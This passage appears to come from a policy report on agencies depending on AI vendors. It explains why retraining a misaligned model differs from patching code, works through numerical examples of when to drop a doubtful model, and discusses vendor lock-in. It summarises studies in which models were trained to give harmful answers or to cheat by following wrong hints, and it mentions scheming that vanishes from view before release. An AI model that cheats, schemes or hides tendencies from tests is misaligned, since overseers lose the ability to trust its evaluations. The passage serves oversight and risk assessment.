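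Officials need a way to compare suppliers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk in the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable models, including the models' raw reasoning. Repeating such assessments could help an agency judge whether a rival supplier was safer.

### Why retraining is not like a patch

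CrowdStrike could trace its outage to an update with 21 input fields for a sensor that handled only 20, and then correct the code. A misaligned tendency in an AI model depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so there is no single faulty line to correct. The developer usually has to train the model further and then test whether the bad behaviour has stopped.

A model that seems to have stopped behaving harmfully may have stopped only under the conditions of the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security holes, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and the harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, which resembled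 the original training, harmful answers were about ten times as common.

Even then, only 0.41% of the answers were harmful, so the repair had helped a lot. But an agency that made a million requests of that kind could expect about 4,100 harmful answers from a model that had passed its safety test. Mixing the bad code with good conversations from the start produced a much worse result. With 20% bad code, the model gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the code-style questions and almost none of the standard ones.

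Further training can also weaken a repair to an AI model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers. It followed the hint on 70.3% of the questions that it could otherwise answer correctly. Ordinary retraining reduced this to 5.9%, but the rate rose to 11.1% after the researchers trained the model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. A vendor could unintentionally weaken its own repair in the same way while training a model to improve it.

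The same researchers also developed a better method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. This cut the cheating to 2.0%, and the rate rose to only 4.1% after the unrelated training. In a second experiment, they used insecure code to make a model misbehave more generally, then repaired it and trained it on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. Harmful answers stayed below 2% with the new method but reached almost 15% with ordinary retraining.

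Retraining can therefore repair a misaligned model, but He and colleagues had planted the faults themselves and knew exactly what to look for. A developer with a real model might not know which behaviour to train against or which prompts would trigger it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have fixed a model should have to show that the unwanted tendency is gone, not merely suppressed. Tests of the finished model may come too late to show this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can appear during training and then disappear from view before release. That possibility is a good reason to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

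Software patches can also fail, and Orion may have had other weaknesses after its repair. But the NSA could check that a specific fault was gone, and no equivalent check yet exists for a model's tendencies.

### The removal rule applied to a doubtful model

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits uses a model that its officials think has an even chance of being misaligned. They put the chance of a serious failure over the next two years at 22% if the model is misaligned and 2% if it is not. The overall risk, *p*, is the average of the two, or 12%. Officials don't need proof of misalignment to use the removal rule, because *p* already includes their doubt.

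In this invented example, a rival model has a risk, *q*, of 2%, so switching would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. Whether that justifies switching depends on how the agency uses the model and how much of the loss it would bear. The agency would also have to weigh the move itself and any lost capability.

| Use of the model | Cost of leaving | Total loss from a failure | Risk reduction needed if the agency bears all the loss | Risk reduction needed if it bears a tenth |
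|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ask it questions | $10 million | $500 million | 2 points | 20 points |
| It drafts decisions on claims | $100 million | $2 billion | 5 points | 50 points |
| Agents handle most claims | $1.2 billion | $8 billion | 15 points | No reduction would be enough |

If the agency bears the whole loss, it should leave in the first two situations but not in the third. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, it has no financial reason to leave in any of them. This is a realistic concern for a benefits agency, because much of the harm would fall on people whose claims it wrongly refused. In the third situation, the agency would lose money by leaving even if it knew the old model would fail and the new one would not.

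The answer also changes if the rival might have the same flaw. If the chance of that is 30%, *q* rises to 8% and switching reduces the risk by only four percentage points. An agency that bears the whole loss should then switch only if its staff use the model just to ask questions.

Retraining creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the model drafts decisions, the agency bears the whole loss, and the rival's risk is still 2%. The vendor retrains the model, and it passes every test. If such retraining removes a misaligned tendency 60% of the time, the remaining risk is 6%, and the agency should stay. At 40%, the remaining risk is 8%, and the agency should leave. Officials can't learn which figure is right from the test results if the model would pass whether or not the tendency remained.

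Greater integration makes leaving less worthwhile only if the cost of leaving grows faster than the possible loss. In the table, the cost grows 120-fold and the loss 16-fold. If the loss also grew 120-fold, it would reach $60 billion in the third situation, and leaving would be worthwhile even if it cut the chance of the loss by just two percentage points. AI agents that can act by themselves might well cause losses that large. Nobody has measured whether the cost or the loss grows faster in a real agency.

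Integrating a vendor's AI model may increase the chance of harm by making the vendor harder to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) mathematically models a customer that depends on an AI vendor. Monitoring costs money and is worth less to a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave, so a locked-in customer does less of it. The vendor is then less likely to get caught and spends less on preventing harm. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when switching is very expensive and 27% when it is much cheaper.

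These percentages come from assumed values, so only their direction matters. The model also leaves out public embarrassment and the vendor's wish to avoid harm, both of which would encourage more care. But if the mechanism is right, a locked-in agency could face a growing risk while collecting less of the evidence it needs to notice that risk. Burnat and Davidson find that strong independent audits would make the vendor take more care no matter how locked in its customer was, because the auditors could find problems that the customer had stopped looking for.
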